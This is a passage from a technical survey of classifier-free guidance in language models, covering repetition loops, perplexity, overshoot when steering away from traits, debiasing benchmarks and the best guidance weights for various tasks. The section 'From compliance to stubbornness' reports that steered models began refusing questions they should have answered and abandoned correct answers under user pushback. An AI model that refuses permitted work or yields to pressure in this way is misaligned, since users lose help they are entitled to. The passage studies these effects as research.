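Sequential Monte Carlo sampling can correct the token-by-token discrepancy. It generates many candidate texts in parallel. After each token, it weights every candidate, then duplicates those with high weights and discards those with low ones. In the two-token example, about 50 of 100 candidates would begin with A and about 50 with B. Multiplying by the normalisers gives the A group a total weight of about 406 and the B group a total weight of 50, so about 89 candidates begin with A after resampling.

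Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, worked out a closely related case, in which a text should be likely under several prompts at once. They choose each token from the normalised product of the prompts' predictions, and the normaliser is the correcting weight. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) likewise reweights partial texts after every token, so that the correction doesn't have to wait for a complete text. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, give the weights for targets that raise a model's distribution to a power, multiply two distributions or divide one by another. Guidance combines these operations, and its weight follows the same pattern:

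weight for each new token = P(token | c)^γ × P(token | c̄)^(1 − γ) / probability with which the sampler chose it

He, Guo and colleagues tested their methods on mathematical reasoning, without contrasting prompts. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) describes earlier work that used sequential Monte Carlo to approximate the tilted distribution in diffusion models, including discrete ones.

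A perfect sampler would still exaggerate, because the distribution it samples from is exaggerated. In the two-token example, the average log ratio of the whole text is 0.88 with ordinary prompting, 1.10 with token-by-token guidance and 1.95 under the tilted distribution, so the correction makes the text more exaggerated. This won't always happen, since a shift towards one opening can also lower the log ratio elsewhere in the text, but the method has no step that tones down a persona.

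Better sampling would not do much for incoherence either, although sequential Monte Carlo does help with hard constraints. Lew and colleagues asked for continuations of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. Blocking forbidden tokens one at a time led to dead ends such as "mortg" and "infl", which obeyed the rule but could not be completed without breaking it. In that task the normaliser is the probability that the next token obeys the rule. It is low near a dead end, so the sampler discards partial texts that get there.

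The normaliser in guidance behaves differently. The next-token probabilities under each prompt add up to one even after a nonsensical opening, so nonsense doesn't reduce the normaliser. Estimation errors can also inflate it. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.04% under the target prompt and, by mistake, one in a billion under the contrast prompt. At γ = 2, this token alone adds 160 to the normaliser, so a sampler that took the normaliser into account would strongly favour any partial text leading up to that token. Token-by-token sampling does depart from the theory, but this explains degeneration poorly, and correcting it could make degeneration worse.

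### How loops sustain themselves

Repetition has a better-established explanation, which predates guidance in language models. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) examined decoding methods that look for the most probable text. It found that these methods often got stuck in loops, and that a model usually gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. These methods also produce text unlike human writing, which doesn't keep to the most probable words.

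Guidance looks for something other than the most probable text, but its output is subject to the same feedback. Each token it selects becomes part of the text that the model reads under both prompts. What happens next depends on how much each prompt encourages a repeat. Treating everything other than a repeat as a single outcome,

guided odds of a repeat = (odds under c̄) × (odds under c / odds under c̄)^γ

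If these odds stay constant, they also equal the average number of further repeats before the text moves on.

| Chance of a repeat under c | Chance of a repeat under c̄ | Further repeats, γ = 1 | Further repeats, γ = 3 | Further repeats, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 7.6 | 38 |
| 99% | 98% | 99 | 404 | 1,650 |

When both prompts make a repeat equally likely, the contrast pass cancels the amplification, and the loop stays as strong as it would be without guidance. This probably happens with patterns that come from the generated text itself, such as list numbering. If the contrast prompt makes the repeat more likely than the main prompt does, guidance weakens the loop.

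The loop strengthens when the repeated words are markers of the target prompt. An enthusiastic prompt makes another exclamation more likely than a neutral one does, even after several exclamations. Words that appear only in the target prompt, and not in the contrast prompt, have a similar advantage because only one of the two passes can copy them from its prompt. As a loop gets longer, the repeated text may outweigh both prompts and bring the two passes' predictions closer together. That might not help, because when repetition is nearly certain, a difference of one percentage point is still a factor of two in the odds, as the last row of the table shows.

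Guidance can also break a loop by promoting one of the many alternatives to a repeat in a real vocabulary. Suppose a repeat has a 60% chance under both prompts, and some marker has a 1% chance under the target prompt and 0.1% under the contrast prompt. At γ = 3, the marker becomes more likely than the repeat and may then start a loop of its own.

In Roman S's GPT-2 outputs, the list already repeated "You're doing well" with the polite prompt and no guidance. It repeated "You're doing well in school" at γ = 1.5 and "Have you ever been to a concert?" at γ = 3. At γ = 5, it repeated "smile" through 14 list items before ending in the fragment "exting". Guidance changed what the model repeated, but it didn't create the tendency to loop. GPT-2 is a small, old model, the prompt began a numbered list, and always taking the top token encourages loops, so we can't tell from this example how much guidance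 adds to repetition in normal use.

Guidance could also increase repetition by narrowing the choice of tokens. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) measured repeated four-token sequences in stories by Llama 2 7B without guidance. The repetition rate was 2.9% when the model sampled from its 20 most likely tokens, 5.1% with 10 tokens and 11.1% with 5. In human stories it was 0.8%. In Sanchez and colleagues' tests, guidance reduced the number of tokens that made up most of the probability, so it should increase repetition too. This is an inference from two separate experiments, and it may not hold at steps where guidance increases entropy.

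### Perplexity and repetition in guided text

Most studies of guided text report perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a separate scoring model. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Out-of-place tokens raise perplexity, but loops usually lower it, so a low score can mean the text is either fluent or repetitive. *Mirostat* found a nearly linear relation between repetition and the logarithm of perplexity.

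Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, provide an unusually detailed series of weights. They guided LLaDA, a diffusion language model, and scored its 64-token texts with GPT-2. These are four of their seven tasks, with their weights converted to γ:

| Task | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use three given words | 43 | 32 | 37 | 45 | 63 | 124 |
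| Express a given sentiment | 84 | 31 | 36 | 53 | 70 | 132 |
| Meet several constraints | 75 | 35 | 40 | 55 | 79 | 130 |
| Write to a given length | 255 | 121 | 125 | 257 | 675 | 1,364 |

Perplexity was lowest at γ = 1.5 in all seven tasks. At γ = 5 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. The rise at large weights is good evidence of less natural text, though LLaDA doesn't write from left to right. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys interpret the fall at γ = 1.5 as better fluency, but blander or more repetitive text could also lower perplexity.

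Left-to-right models show a similar rise over a smaller range. Pei and colleagues had OPT-6.7B continue positive film reviews in a negative tone, then scored the continuations with GPT-3. Perplexity was 51.3 with no steering, 53.5 with a prompt alone and 68.4 at γ = 2. The reverse task gave almost the same pattern. Some of this increase may come from successful steering, because a review that suddenly changes tone is hard to predict even when it is well written. The researchers found the continuations grammatical on inspection.

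Their detoxification test used a description of toxic text as the contrast, at a weight equivalent to γ = 2. Perplexity rose from 49.9 to 51.7 on random prompts and from 62.9 to 69.1 on toxic ones, but neither change was statistically significant. Human raters judged 56.5% of the guided texts fluent, compared with 61.5% of the unguided ones, and this difference wasn't significant either. The increase in perplexity became significant when the researchers replaced the general description with a toxic sentence similar to each prompt, so the choice of contrast can matter as well as the weight.

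Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured variety as well as perplexity in *DExperts*. In one test they contrasted GPT-2 Large with a copy trained on toxic comments, using a formula equivalent to γ = 3. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 52.0. The share of distinct three-token sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73, while the share of distinct single tokens stayed at 0.58. They sampled only from tokens to which the original model assigned fairly high probability, so very improbable tokens can't explain the decline.

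Their full method largely avoided the problem. It added to the original model's output twice the difference between a copy trained on non-toxic comments and the toxic copy. The share of distinct three-token sequences stayed at 0.84, and perplexity rose only to 32.4. Both copies had learned to write like internet commenters, so that style mostly cancelled out and toxicity made up more of the remaining difference. No value of γ corresponds exactly to the full method, but the result supports the earlier argument for choosing two prompts that differ only in the intended trait.

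The *DExperts* figures count distinct sequences across 25 continuations of the same prompt, each no longer than 20 tokens. A lower figure can mean that the continuations resemble one another, even if none of them repeats itself. Pei and colleagues' texts were 32 or 64 tokens long. None of these experiments used guided texts several paragraphs long, where feedback has the most time to build up.

Some observations at larger weights are more favourable. In Sanchez and colleagues' chatbot study, volunteers saw no loss of relevance to the user's question until γ reached 4. *Context Steering* describes its Llama 2 answers about Newton's second law as highly coherent across the range of weights, up to γ = 4, though it prints only selected excerpts.

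Automatic tests can also miss damage that a reader would notice. Roman S trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to withhold personal data and contrasted that instruction with its opposite. At weights of 3 and above, the model still passed his privacy tests and generally answered knowledge questions correctly. But when a user asked its name, it replied "you don't have personal name", which starts in lowercase and confuses the user with the assistant.

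## When does steering away from a trait end in its opposite?

People often use guidance to remove a trait. The contrast prompt describes an unwanted persona, such as a rude or prejudiced speaker, and the target prompt is plain. Weights above one push the text further from the persona than the plain prompt would. Past some weight, the text may start to show the opposite trait, but that weight varies from sentence to sentence and depends on what counts as neutral.

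### Who decides what is neutral

One option is to define neutral text as whatever the model writes under the plain prompt. By this standard, a weight of 1 is neutral and every larger weight overshoots. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (2025) proposes a debiasing rule of this kind. It takes the difference between the predictions with and without a biasing context, and subtracts a multiple of that difference from the biased prediction. The multiple is the same as γ, so a multiple of 1 returns the plain prediction exactly. This standard is a poor fit for debiasing, because people usually debias a model when its plain output is already biased.

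A balanced benchmark sets a different standard, in which a neutral model chooses the stereotyped option half the time. A third standard is a human norm, which may be a fact or a moral judgement. Even odds of "he" and "she" after "nurse" don't match the actual gender balance of the profession, and whether they should is a moral judgement. Sometimes neither option, nor any balance between them, is right. A test used by He and colleagues includes questions such as whether a grandson or his grandfather was uncomfortable using a phone, where the correct answer is that the text doesn't say.

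In this section, neutrality means that a word marking the trait and its opposite are equally likely, unless a study defines neutrality differently. Steering overshoots when the opposite word becomes the more likely of the two.

### The weight at which the odds reverse

Log-odds are the logarithm of one word's probability divided by the other's. They are positive when the trait-marked word is more likely, negative when its opposite is, and zero when the two are equal. Let L̄ be the log-odds under the contrast prompt and L the log-odds under the plain one. In these terms, the earlier formula for guided odds becomes

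guided log-odds = L̄ + γ (L − L̄)

This is a straight line in γ. It reaches zero at

crossing weight = L̄ / (L̄ − L)

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, prove the same linear relation for any two tokens.

Suppose the contrast prompt describes a gloomy persona, and the model is choosing between "terrible" and "wonderful". In a review of a mediocre film, the log-odds of "terrible" are +2 under the gloomy prompt and +0.5 under the plain one. In a report about a flood, they are +3 and +2.5. These numbers are invented. The percentages give the probability of "terrible" when only these two words are possible.

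| Guidance weight | Film review: log-odds | "terrible" | Flood report: log-odds | "terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 88% | +3 | 95% |
| 1 | +0.5 | 62% | +2.5 | 92% |
| 1.33 | 0 | 50% | +2.33 | 91% |
| 3 | −2.5 | 8% | +1.5 | 82% |
| 6 | −7 | 0.1% | 0 | 50% |

The film review crosses neutral at a weight of 2 / 1.5, or 1.33, and the flood report at 3 / 0.5, or 6. At a weight of 3, the review is strongly positive, while the flood report still has its original lean. No single weight makes both neutral. A long text contains many such choices, so at a fixed weight it can overshoot in one sentence and keep its original lean in the next.

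The crossing weight also equals 1 + L / (L̄ − L). The numerator is the plain model's lean, and the denominator is how much the persona adds to it. Overshoot therefore starts at a low weight when the plain model is nearly neutral and the persona changes the odds a lot. A single weight would work everywhere only if the persona multiplied every lean by the same factor, but here it multiplies the first lean by 4 and the second by 1.2.

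If the persona adds nothing, guidance doesn't change the odds at any weight. If the persona prompt makes the marked word less likely than the plain prompt does, guidance makes the lean worse. *SDGBiasBench* (2026), a study of bias in models that read images and text, describes an intermediate case, in which the two contrasted predictions are close and the correction is small and more susceptible to noise.

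The flood report also shows why making "terrible" and "wonderful" equally likely can be a poor goal. "Terrible" is the right word for most floods, but at a weight of 6 the model would produce "wonderful" for half of them.

### When reversal is the aim, and when it is an error

Gong and colleagues try to reverse the odds between two answers. They study a technique in which a model describes its own internal representations in words. When the representation comes from a sentence about purple broccoli, the model still tends to answer "green", because broccoli is usually green. Their method contrasts the prediction with one from a prompt that lacks the unusual information. With Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the share of answers giving the unusual colour from 39% to 72%. In each of the four models they tested, at least a quarter of the answers to these two-colour questions still didn't give the unusual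 colour, as one would expect if the items have different crossing weights.

Chang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an unwanted reversal in contrastive decoding. They argue that if the large and small models were trained on different text, and the small one is much more likely to mention Biden than Trump, subtraction would reverse that tendency and could produce the false statement that Trump was president from 2020 to 2024.

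The algebra supports a weaker version of their argument. Subtraction always moves the odds away from the small model's more likely name, but it reverses them only above a certain weight. Suppose the large model gives "Biden" 60% and the small one 80%, with only one other name possible. The odds reverse at a weight of about 1.4, and at a weight of 2 "Biden" falls to 36%. If the large model gives "Biden" 90% and the small one 95%, the odds don't reverse until a weight of about 3.9.

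### A persona has many opposites

Most personas have no one-word opposite. He et al. tested one such persona by steering Llama 2 7B chat away from the context "I am weak in STEM" and asking about Newton's second law. They used a strength of −3 on that context, which corresponds to γ = 3 when the context is the contrast. The answer stated the law, gave F = ma, defined the three symbols, and noted that the law underlies much of physics, but it did not address an expert.

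Steering equally strongly away from "I am proficient in STEM" gave nearly the same answer. If steering away from a persona led to its opposite, the two answers should have differed sharply. Both resembled an encyclopedia entry, which is probably what the model writes when it has no information about the reader.

He et al. suggest that "low STEM proficiency" has several opposites, including high proficiency in art, an interest in STEM, and average STEM proficiency. Steering away from this persona may lead to an average of them, which has no clear meaning.

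The guided rule suggests, more specifically, that steering away from a trait produces its opposite only if the persona prompt suppresses that opposite. Suppose a plain answer opens with "Newton's" 90% of the time, the expert-sounding "Recall" 1% of the time, and the consoling "Don't" (as in "Don't worry") 0.1% of the time. Under the weak-in-STEM context, these become 50%, 0.5% and 40%, and other words make up the rest in both cases. At γ = 3, "Newton's" rises to 96% and "Don't" all but disappears, but "Recall" reaches only 1.3% because the persona had only halved its probability. If the persona had cut it to 0.1% instead, "Recall" would reach about 25%. When a persona prompt mostly adds its own markers, guidance therefore removes those markers but does little to promote the opposite trait.

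Another of their answers is a partial exception. When the model was steered away from a user with a D- in elementary school science, it called Newton's second law "the law of torque" and explained it in terms of rotation. This sounds more advanced than the usual answer, but the name is wrong and the explanation confuses the law with its rotational counterpart.

### Sentiment and toxicity

Liu and colleagues tested whether steering away from one sentiment produces the other. They contrasted GPT-2 Large with a copy trained on negative film reviews, at a weight equivalent to γ = 3. They used neutral prompts for which the unsteered model had written positive continuations half the time. Steering away from the negative copy raised the share of positive continuations to 61%, while steering away from a copy trained on positive reviews lowered it to 34%.

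These results are overshoots when measured against the plain model, but fairly mild ones for such a large weight. They were also easy to produce, because the prompts were evenly balanced to begin with and any effect would tip them. The share of positive continuations rose from 0% to only 4% for prompts that had led only to negative ones, and fell from 99% to 94% for strongly positive prompts. As in the flood report, most of the lean toward positive or negative came from the text itself.

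Adding a model of the wanted sentiment worked much better. Liu and colleagues' full method, which used both positive and negative copies at a higher strength, made 94% of continuations positive for neutral prompts and 36% for strongly negative prompts. The strengths aren't directly comparable, but the researchers concluded that steering away from negative sentiment doesn't guide the output strongly enough towards positive sentiment.

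Toxicity can't fall below zero, but it has no obvious opposite. In Liu and colleagues' detoxification test, also at γ = 3, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 19%. Pei and colleagues tested detoxification at a wide range of weights. They also measured OPT-6.7B's gender bias, with "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes" as the contrast. The table gives their results with the weights converted to γ.

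| γ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.299 | 0.272 | 0.274 | 0.253 | 0.236 | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| Gender bias (0 to 0.5) | 0.201 | 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.164 |

Toxicity fell by 0.076 between γ = 1 and γ = 2, but by only another 0.086 between γ = 2 and γ = 6, and it never got close to zero. The score can't drop below zero, so it wouldn't show an overshoot into, for example, excessive politeness. The texts became less similar to their prompts as the weight rose, and Pei and colleagues noticed that in some of them the model avoided toxicity by changing the topic.

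### Gender bias that falls and then rises

The gender figures are more informative because the scale has a neutral point in the middle. Pei and colleagues gave the model sentences about people in 40 occupations and measured the probability that the next pronoun was female. Bias is the distance from 50%, averaged over the occupations. It was lowest at a weight of 2.5 and rose gradually at higher weights.

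Their results for individual occupations at γ = 1 and γ = 2 suggest why. A straight line through each occupation's log-odds at these two weights gives an estimate of the weight at which the occupation would reach even odds. The estimate is rough because the published probabilities are averages over several sentences.

| Occupation | Female pronoun, γ = 1 | Female pronoun, γ = 2 | Estimated crossing weight |
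|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | 47.6% | 68.1% | 1.1 |
| Mechanic | 27.6% | 51.4% | 1.9 |
| Farmer | 20.5% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| CEO | 15.1% | 18.1% | 8.9 |
| Nurse | 80.5% | 80.8% | none above 1 |

At γ = 2, the pronouns for three occupations (mechanic, salesperson and teacher) changed from mostly male to mostly female. Salesperson went from nearly balanced to clearly female, so the intervention created a bias where there had been almost none.

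Crossings alone could account for at least some of the later rise in average bias, though Pei and colleagues think it most likely comes from large weights corrupting the model's predictions. Extending the straight lines for all 40 occupations to γ = 3 gives an average bias of 0.164, up from 0.157 at γ = 2. The measured value was 0.150, so the lines overstate the effect, but they show that the average can rise without any corruption.

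The problem with nurse is different, because guidance seems to have pushed the model towards "she" in general more than away from stereotypes. Female pronouns became more likely for 33 of the 40 occupations, whatever the stereotype. They were already the more likely choice for ten occupations, and steering increased the imbalance in eight of those.

Another of their tests supports this reading. They prompted the same model, without guidance, with "The following text does not exhibit gender stereotypes". Female pronouns became less likely for 35 of the 40 occupations, and bias rose from 0.201 to 0.254. In this model, any mention of gender stereotypes apparently makes "he" more likely, with or without the "not", so subtracting that effect makes "she" more likely.

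*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) offers a way to check for such a uniform push. On a yes/no question, the contrast only adds a number to the log-odds of "yes". The study replaced that number with the same constant for every question, and tried constants from −6 to 6 on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the best contrastive method and 85.5% for the model without contrast. On that benchmark, varying the number from question to question contributed nothing useful. A similar test would show how much of a debiasing result comes from pushing every answer in the same direction.

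### Stereotype scores that cross 50

*Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Tong, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark with sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", where "soft" is the stereotyped option and "determined" is the anti-stereotyped one. The score is the percentage of sentences where the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

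Their main method adds to a model the difference between a small model trained on anti-stereotypes and one trained on stereotypes. It involves three models, so its strength has no equivalent γ. At a strength of 1, GPT-2 Medium's score fell from 61.4 to 50.1 for race and from 62.6 to 46.9 for religion, but only from 65.6 to 63.1 for gender. That strength was about right for race, slightly too much for religion and far too little for gender. The overshoot for religion could be chance, because it is small and comes from a single run on a few hundred sentences, but the differences between the three biases are much larger.

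One of their tests, which matches the guided rule at γ = 2, contrasts GPT-2 Small with a copy trained on gender stereotypes. The gender score rose from 62.7 to 63.6, slightly further from neutral, when the stereotypes came from Reddit comments, but fell to 51.0 when they came from the benchmark's own sentences. This near-perfect neutrality is partly an artefact of training on the same kind of sentences as the test. Since the model and the weight were the same in both cases, the difference also shows how much the crossing weight depends on the contrast.

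A model can score 50 without being neutral on any sentence, if it strongly favours the stereotype in half of them and strongly opposes it in the other half. Occupations can't cancel out like this in Pei and colleagues' measure, which may be one reason the measure never came near zero.

The best weight can also depend on the measure. Tong and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 5. The stereotype score was closest to 50 at a weight of 1, but a measure of how much next-word predictions differ between groups was lowest at 3.

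### From compliance to stubbornness

Dong and colleagues recently measured behaviour instead of word choice, using models that should answer questions within a given domain and refuse others. Contrasting the instructions with the default "You are a helpful assistant" made the models refuse more. As the weight rose, they also began refusing questions they should have answered, so steering away from general helpfulness made them unhelpful. A contrast prompt that explicitly described the unwanted behaviour largely avoided this. With that prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still accepted 97.1% of the questions within its domain.

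*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found a similar reversal when using activation steering to stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning correct answers under user pushback. With strong steering, the model hardly ever changed its answers. Cases where it abandoned a correct answer fell from 6.1% to zero, but cases where it corrected a wrong one also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so overall accuracy didn't change. The result may not generalise, since the same approach had only a weak effect on Qwen3-8B and no more effect than a random direction on OLMo-2 7B.

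In other activation studies, steering reduced bias but left the models well short of neutral. *CogBias* (2026) tested 31 steering strengths against cognitive biases in two models, and bias fell steadily as strength rose. The best settings removed 26% to 32% of the bias, and which setting was best depended on the model and the type of bias. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) used one strength per model and reports modest debiasing, with some loss of correct answers.

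### Methods that can stop at neutral

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) is the clearest case of bias flattening near zero. Its method makes larger corrections to inputs whose internal representations lie further along a gender direction, so less biased inputs change little. Gender bias fell to nearly zero in two of the models. Guidance instead bases its correction on the gap between the persona and the plain model, which may be large even where the plain model is already neutral.

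Some older methods limit the correction by applying it in only one direction. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) lowers the probability of tokens that become more likely when a prompt encourages the unwanted behaviour. *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (2023) extended the method to political bias. *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation* (2024) suppresses tokens favoured by a model trained to expose bias and preserves the rest.

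A one-sided rule can still overshoot, but more slowly. In the film review, the gloomy prompt makes "terrible" about 1.4 times as likely as the plain prompt does, and "wonderful" about a third as likely. Most of guidance's effect therefore comes from promoting "wonderful". If the rule penalised "terrible" as guidance does but left the score of "wonderful" unchanged, "terrible" would still have a 45% share at γ = 3, compared with 8% under guidance. However, a one-sided rule also corrects less where the plain model is strongly biased, and the 2021 study found that its method reduces bias without eliminating it.

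## At what weight does quality fall in language model experiments?

The weight at which quality starts to fall varies as widely as the weight at which a bias reverses. One translation model got worse at 1.05, the smallest increase tested. Volunteers judging a chatbot noticed no loss of relevance until the weight reached 4. On tasks with a right answer, models mostly do best at weights between 1 and 2, while the best results for adopting a style or persona come at 3 or higher.

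The table compares nine experiments. One, from *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Most experiments covered only a few weights, so the true peaks may lie between the weights listed.

| Task | Model | Best weight tested | Weight at which results fell below ordinary prompting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
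| Translate French to English | mT0 | 1 | 1.05 | Sanchez and colleagues |
| Solve competition maths problems | Qwen3-32B | 1 | 1.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Translate French to English | Bloom-3B | 1.1 | above 1.25 | Sanchez and colleagues |
| Write a Python function in one attempt | CodeGen-350M | 1.1 | 1.5 | Sanchez and colleagues |
| Write code in a named language | GPT-J | 1.25 | none up to 1.75 | Sanchez and colleagues |
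| Obey formatting rules | Qwen-2.5-32B | 2 | 3 | Dong and colleagues |
| Answer in an unusual style | GPT4All-J | 3 | 4 (relevance to the question) | Sanchez and colleagues |
| Adopt a persona's opinions | Qwen-2.5-32B | 3 | none up to 3 | Dong and colleagues |
| Tailor film descriptions to a taste | Llama 2 7B chat | 4 | about 5 (garbled text) | He and colleagues |

### Writing code

HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems. Each one gives the model a function's name and a description of what it should do, and automatic tests check the code that the model writes. Sanchez and colleagues ran CodeGen-350M, a small code-writing model, at six weights. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes the tests, and pass@100 is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does. These are the results at a temperature of 0.2:

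| γ | 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 11.0% | 11.8% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| Pass@100 | 22.0% | 20.1% | 18.9% | 18.3% | 18.2% | 17.6% |

The gain at a weight of 1.1 amounts to little more than one extra problem out of 164, and the loss at 2 amounts to about four. But pass@100 fell as soon as the weight rose above 1.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and its average pass@100 is 93%, because 100 attempts nearly always solve the easy problem and have an 87% chance of solving the hard one. If guidance raises the easy problem's success rate to 70% and lowers the hard one's to zero, average pass@1 rises to 35%, but average pass@100 falls to 50% because the model no longer produces the rare attempts that solved the hard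 problem.

Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the unguided model solved occasionally and the guided model never solved. Without guidance (γ = 1), the model solved twice as many problems in 100 attempts as in one, but at γ = 1.25 it solved only 1.7 times as many. At γ = 2 the ratio was back to about two, because guidance had also made single attempts worse. Lost variety therefore explains the results at small weights better than those at γ = 2.

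The usable range of weights also depended on the temperature. At 0.8, pass@1 was 7.2% without guidance, peaked at 8.3% at γ = 1.25, and was still 7.4% at γ = 2. Guidance tends to narrow the choice of tokens, so it may have offset some of the extra randomness. If so, lowering the temperature worked better, since the unguided model scored 11.0% at a temperature of 0.2, more than the model scored at 0.6 or 0.8 with any weight.

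Sanchez and colleagues also tested CodeGen models with 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but both the preprint and the conference version give the two models identical figures, to the last decimal. At least one set must be a mistake, and neither is safe to use.

CodeGen-350M performed worst on HumanEval at a weight of 2, but on another task it did much better at 2 than at 1. Sanchez and colleagues prompted it 1,600 times at each weight for a function that returns a red square as a grid of numbers. The share of programs that ran without errors rose from 26% to 36%, and the share that returned the right type of object rose from 18% to 34%. The prompt states exactly what the function should return, and the unguided model usually failed to follow it, so strengthening the prompt's influence made a common fault less frequent. A typical HumanEval problem also requires the model to work out a method,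 which the prompt doesn't supply. The red square task used only one prompt, so the contrast between the two tasks is only suggestive.

In another test, GPT-J had to write code in C, Java or Python. Sanchez and colleagues report that it used the right language 73% of the time at γ = 1, 86% at 1.25, 81% at 1.5 and 77% at 1.75. Their breakdown by prompt shows what went wrong in the 75 samples per weight for which the prompt named a language:

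| γ | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 57 | 65 | 62 | 58 |
| Wrong language | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Not code | 14 | 7 | 11 | 15 |

The decline after γ = 1.25 came entirely from the model more often producing output that wasn't code. It hardly ever confused the languages at higher weights. These counts give slightly different percentages from the reported 76% at γ = 1 and 87% at γ = 1.25. With so few samples, the difference between those two weights could be chance.

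### Translation, arithmetic and short answers

Sanchez and colleagues also had three models translate French into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A dash means they reported no score at that weight.

| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 1.05 | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-3B | 14.2 | – | 15.8 | 14.2 |
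| RedPajama-Incite-3B | 15.0 | – | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Bloom-3B, one example in the prompt | 29.8 | 29.2 | 28.5 | – |
| mT0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 27.8 | – |

The two Bloom-3B rows are the most informative. Adding one worked example to the prompt doubled the score, and with that example in place, guidance only made the translations worse. The model and the task were the same, so the difference probably comes from how well the prompt already worked. Without an example, Bloom may not have consistently treated the text as a translation task, and guidance could help with that. Once the example made the task clear, the remaining errors were presumably in the translation itself. mT0 had already been trained to follow prompts, which would explain why it behaved like Bloom with an example. This evidence is fairly thin, and the conference version omits the translation experiment.

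The best weight can be below 1. He et al. gave a model a user's past tweets and asked it to paraphrase a new one in the same style. They scored the result from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the user's real tweet. The score was 0.40 when the model ignored the past tweets (γ = 0), 0.42 at γ = 0.5, 0.39 at γ = 1 and 0.36 at γ = 1.2. They attribute the decline to irrelevant material in the past tweets, which guidance amplifies along with the style.

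On arithmetic word problems, a large guidance weight can make a model's reasoning worse even while it follows the prompt's format. Sanchez and colleagues tested WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B with chain-of-thought prompts, which contain examples of problems worked out step by step. They counted an answer as valid if their software could find a final result in the expected form, such as "The answer is" followed by a number. Small weights increased the share of answers that were valid and the share that were correct. Large weights kept invalid answers rare but lowered accuracy. In the conference version of the paper, accuracy starts to fall above a weight of about 1.5.

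The log ratio may explain this. Every example in the prompt ends with the same phrase, so the phrase is much more likely with the prompt than without it, and guidance strongly favours it. Whether the model writes 30 or 32 for 24 divided by 0.8 depends mostly on the arithmetic it has just written, which is in the context both with and without the prompt. The log ratio is therefore a poor guide to which number is right, and a large weight can amplify small, accidental differences in that ratio.

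Sanchez and colleagues also compared 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families on nine standard benchmarks, using a single weight of 1.5. Most of the answers are only a word or two long, so errors have little time to build up. All 15 models improved on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. The smallest Pythia model gained the most, rising from 32.8% to 47.4%, while the largest LLaMA model rose from 79.1% to 84.0%. All 15 got slightly worse on WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a sentence refers to, and the researchers could not explain why.

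On two other benchmarks, the result depended on the model. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, every GPT-2 model gained at most about a point, but every LLaMA model lost 1.5 to 3.3 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the smallest GPT-2 model rose from 48.7% to 57.0%, while all four LLaMA models declined. A weight that helps a weak model give the right kind of answer can make a stronger model less accurate.

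### What volunteers noticed

The study of GPT4All-J, a small chatbot, found a much higher best weight. Sanchez and colleagues combined 25 system prompts, such as requests for an epic poem or a mathematical proof, with 46 ordinary questions. For each combination, they generated one answer without guidance and one at a random weight from 1 to 6. Volunteers who didn't know which answer was which chose the one that better followed the system prompt and the one that better addressed the user's question.

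The 71 volunteers cast 611 votes. When judging how well answers followed the system prompt, they preferred guided answers most often at γ = 3, choosing them 75% of the time. When judging relevance to the question, they chose the guided answer 52% of the time at that weight, so they saw no loss, but relevance fell from γ = 4 onwards. If the votes were spread evenly, each weight received about 100, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points around 50%. The 75% preference at γ = 3 is well outside this margin, but a small loss of relevance there could easily have gone unnoticed, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

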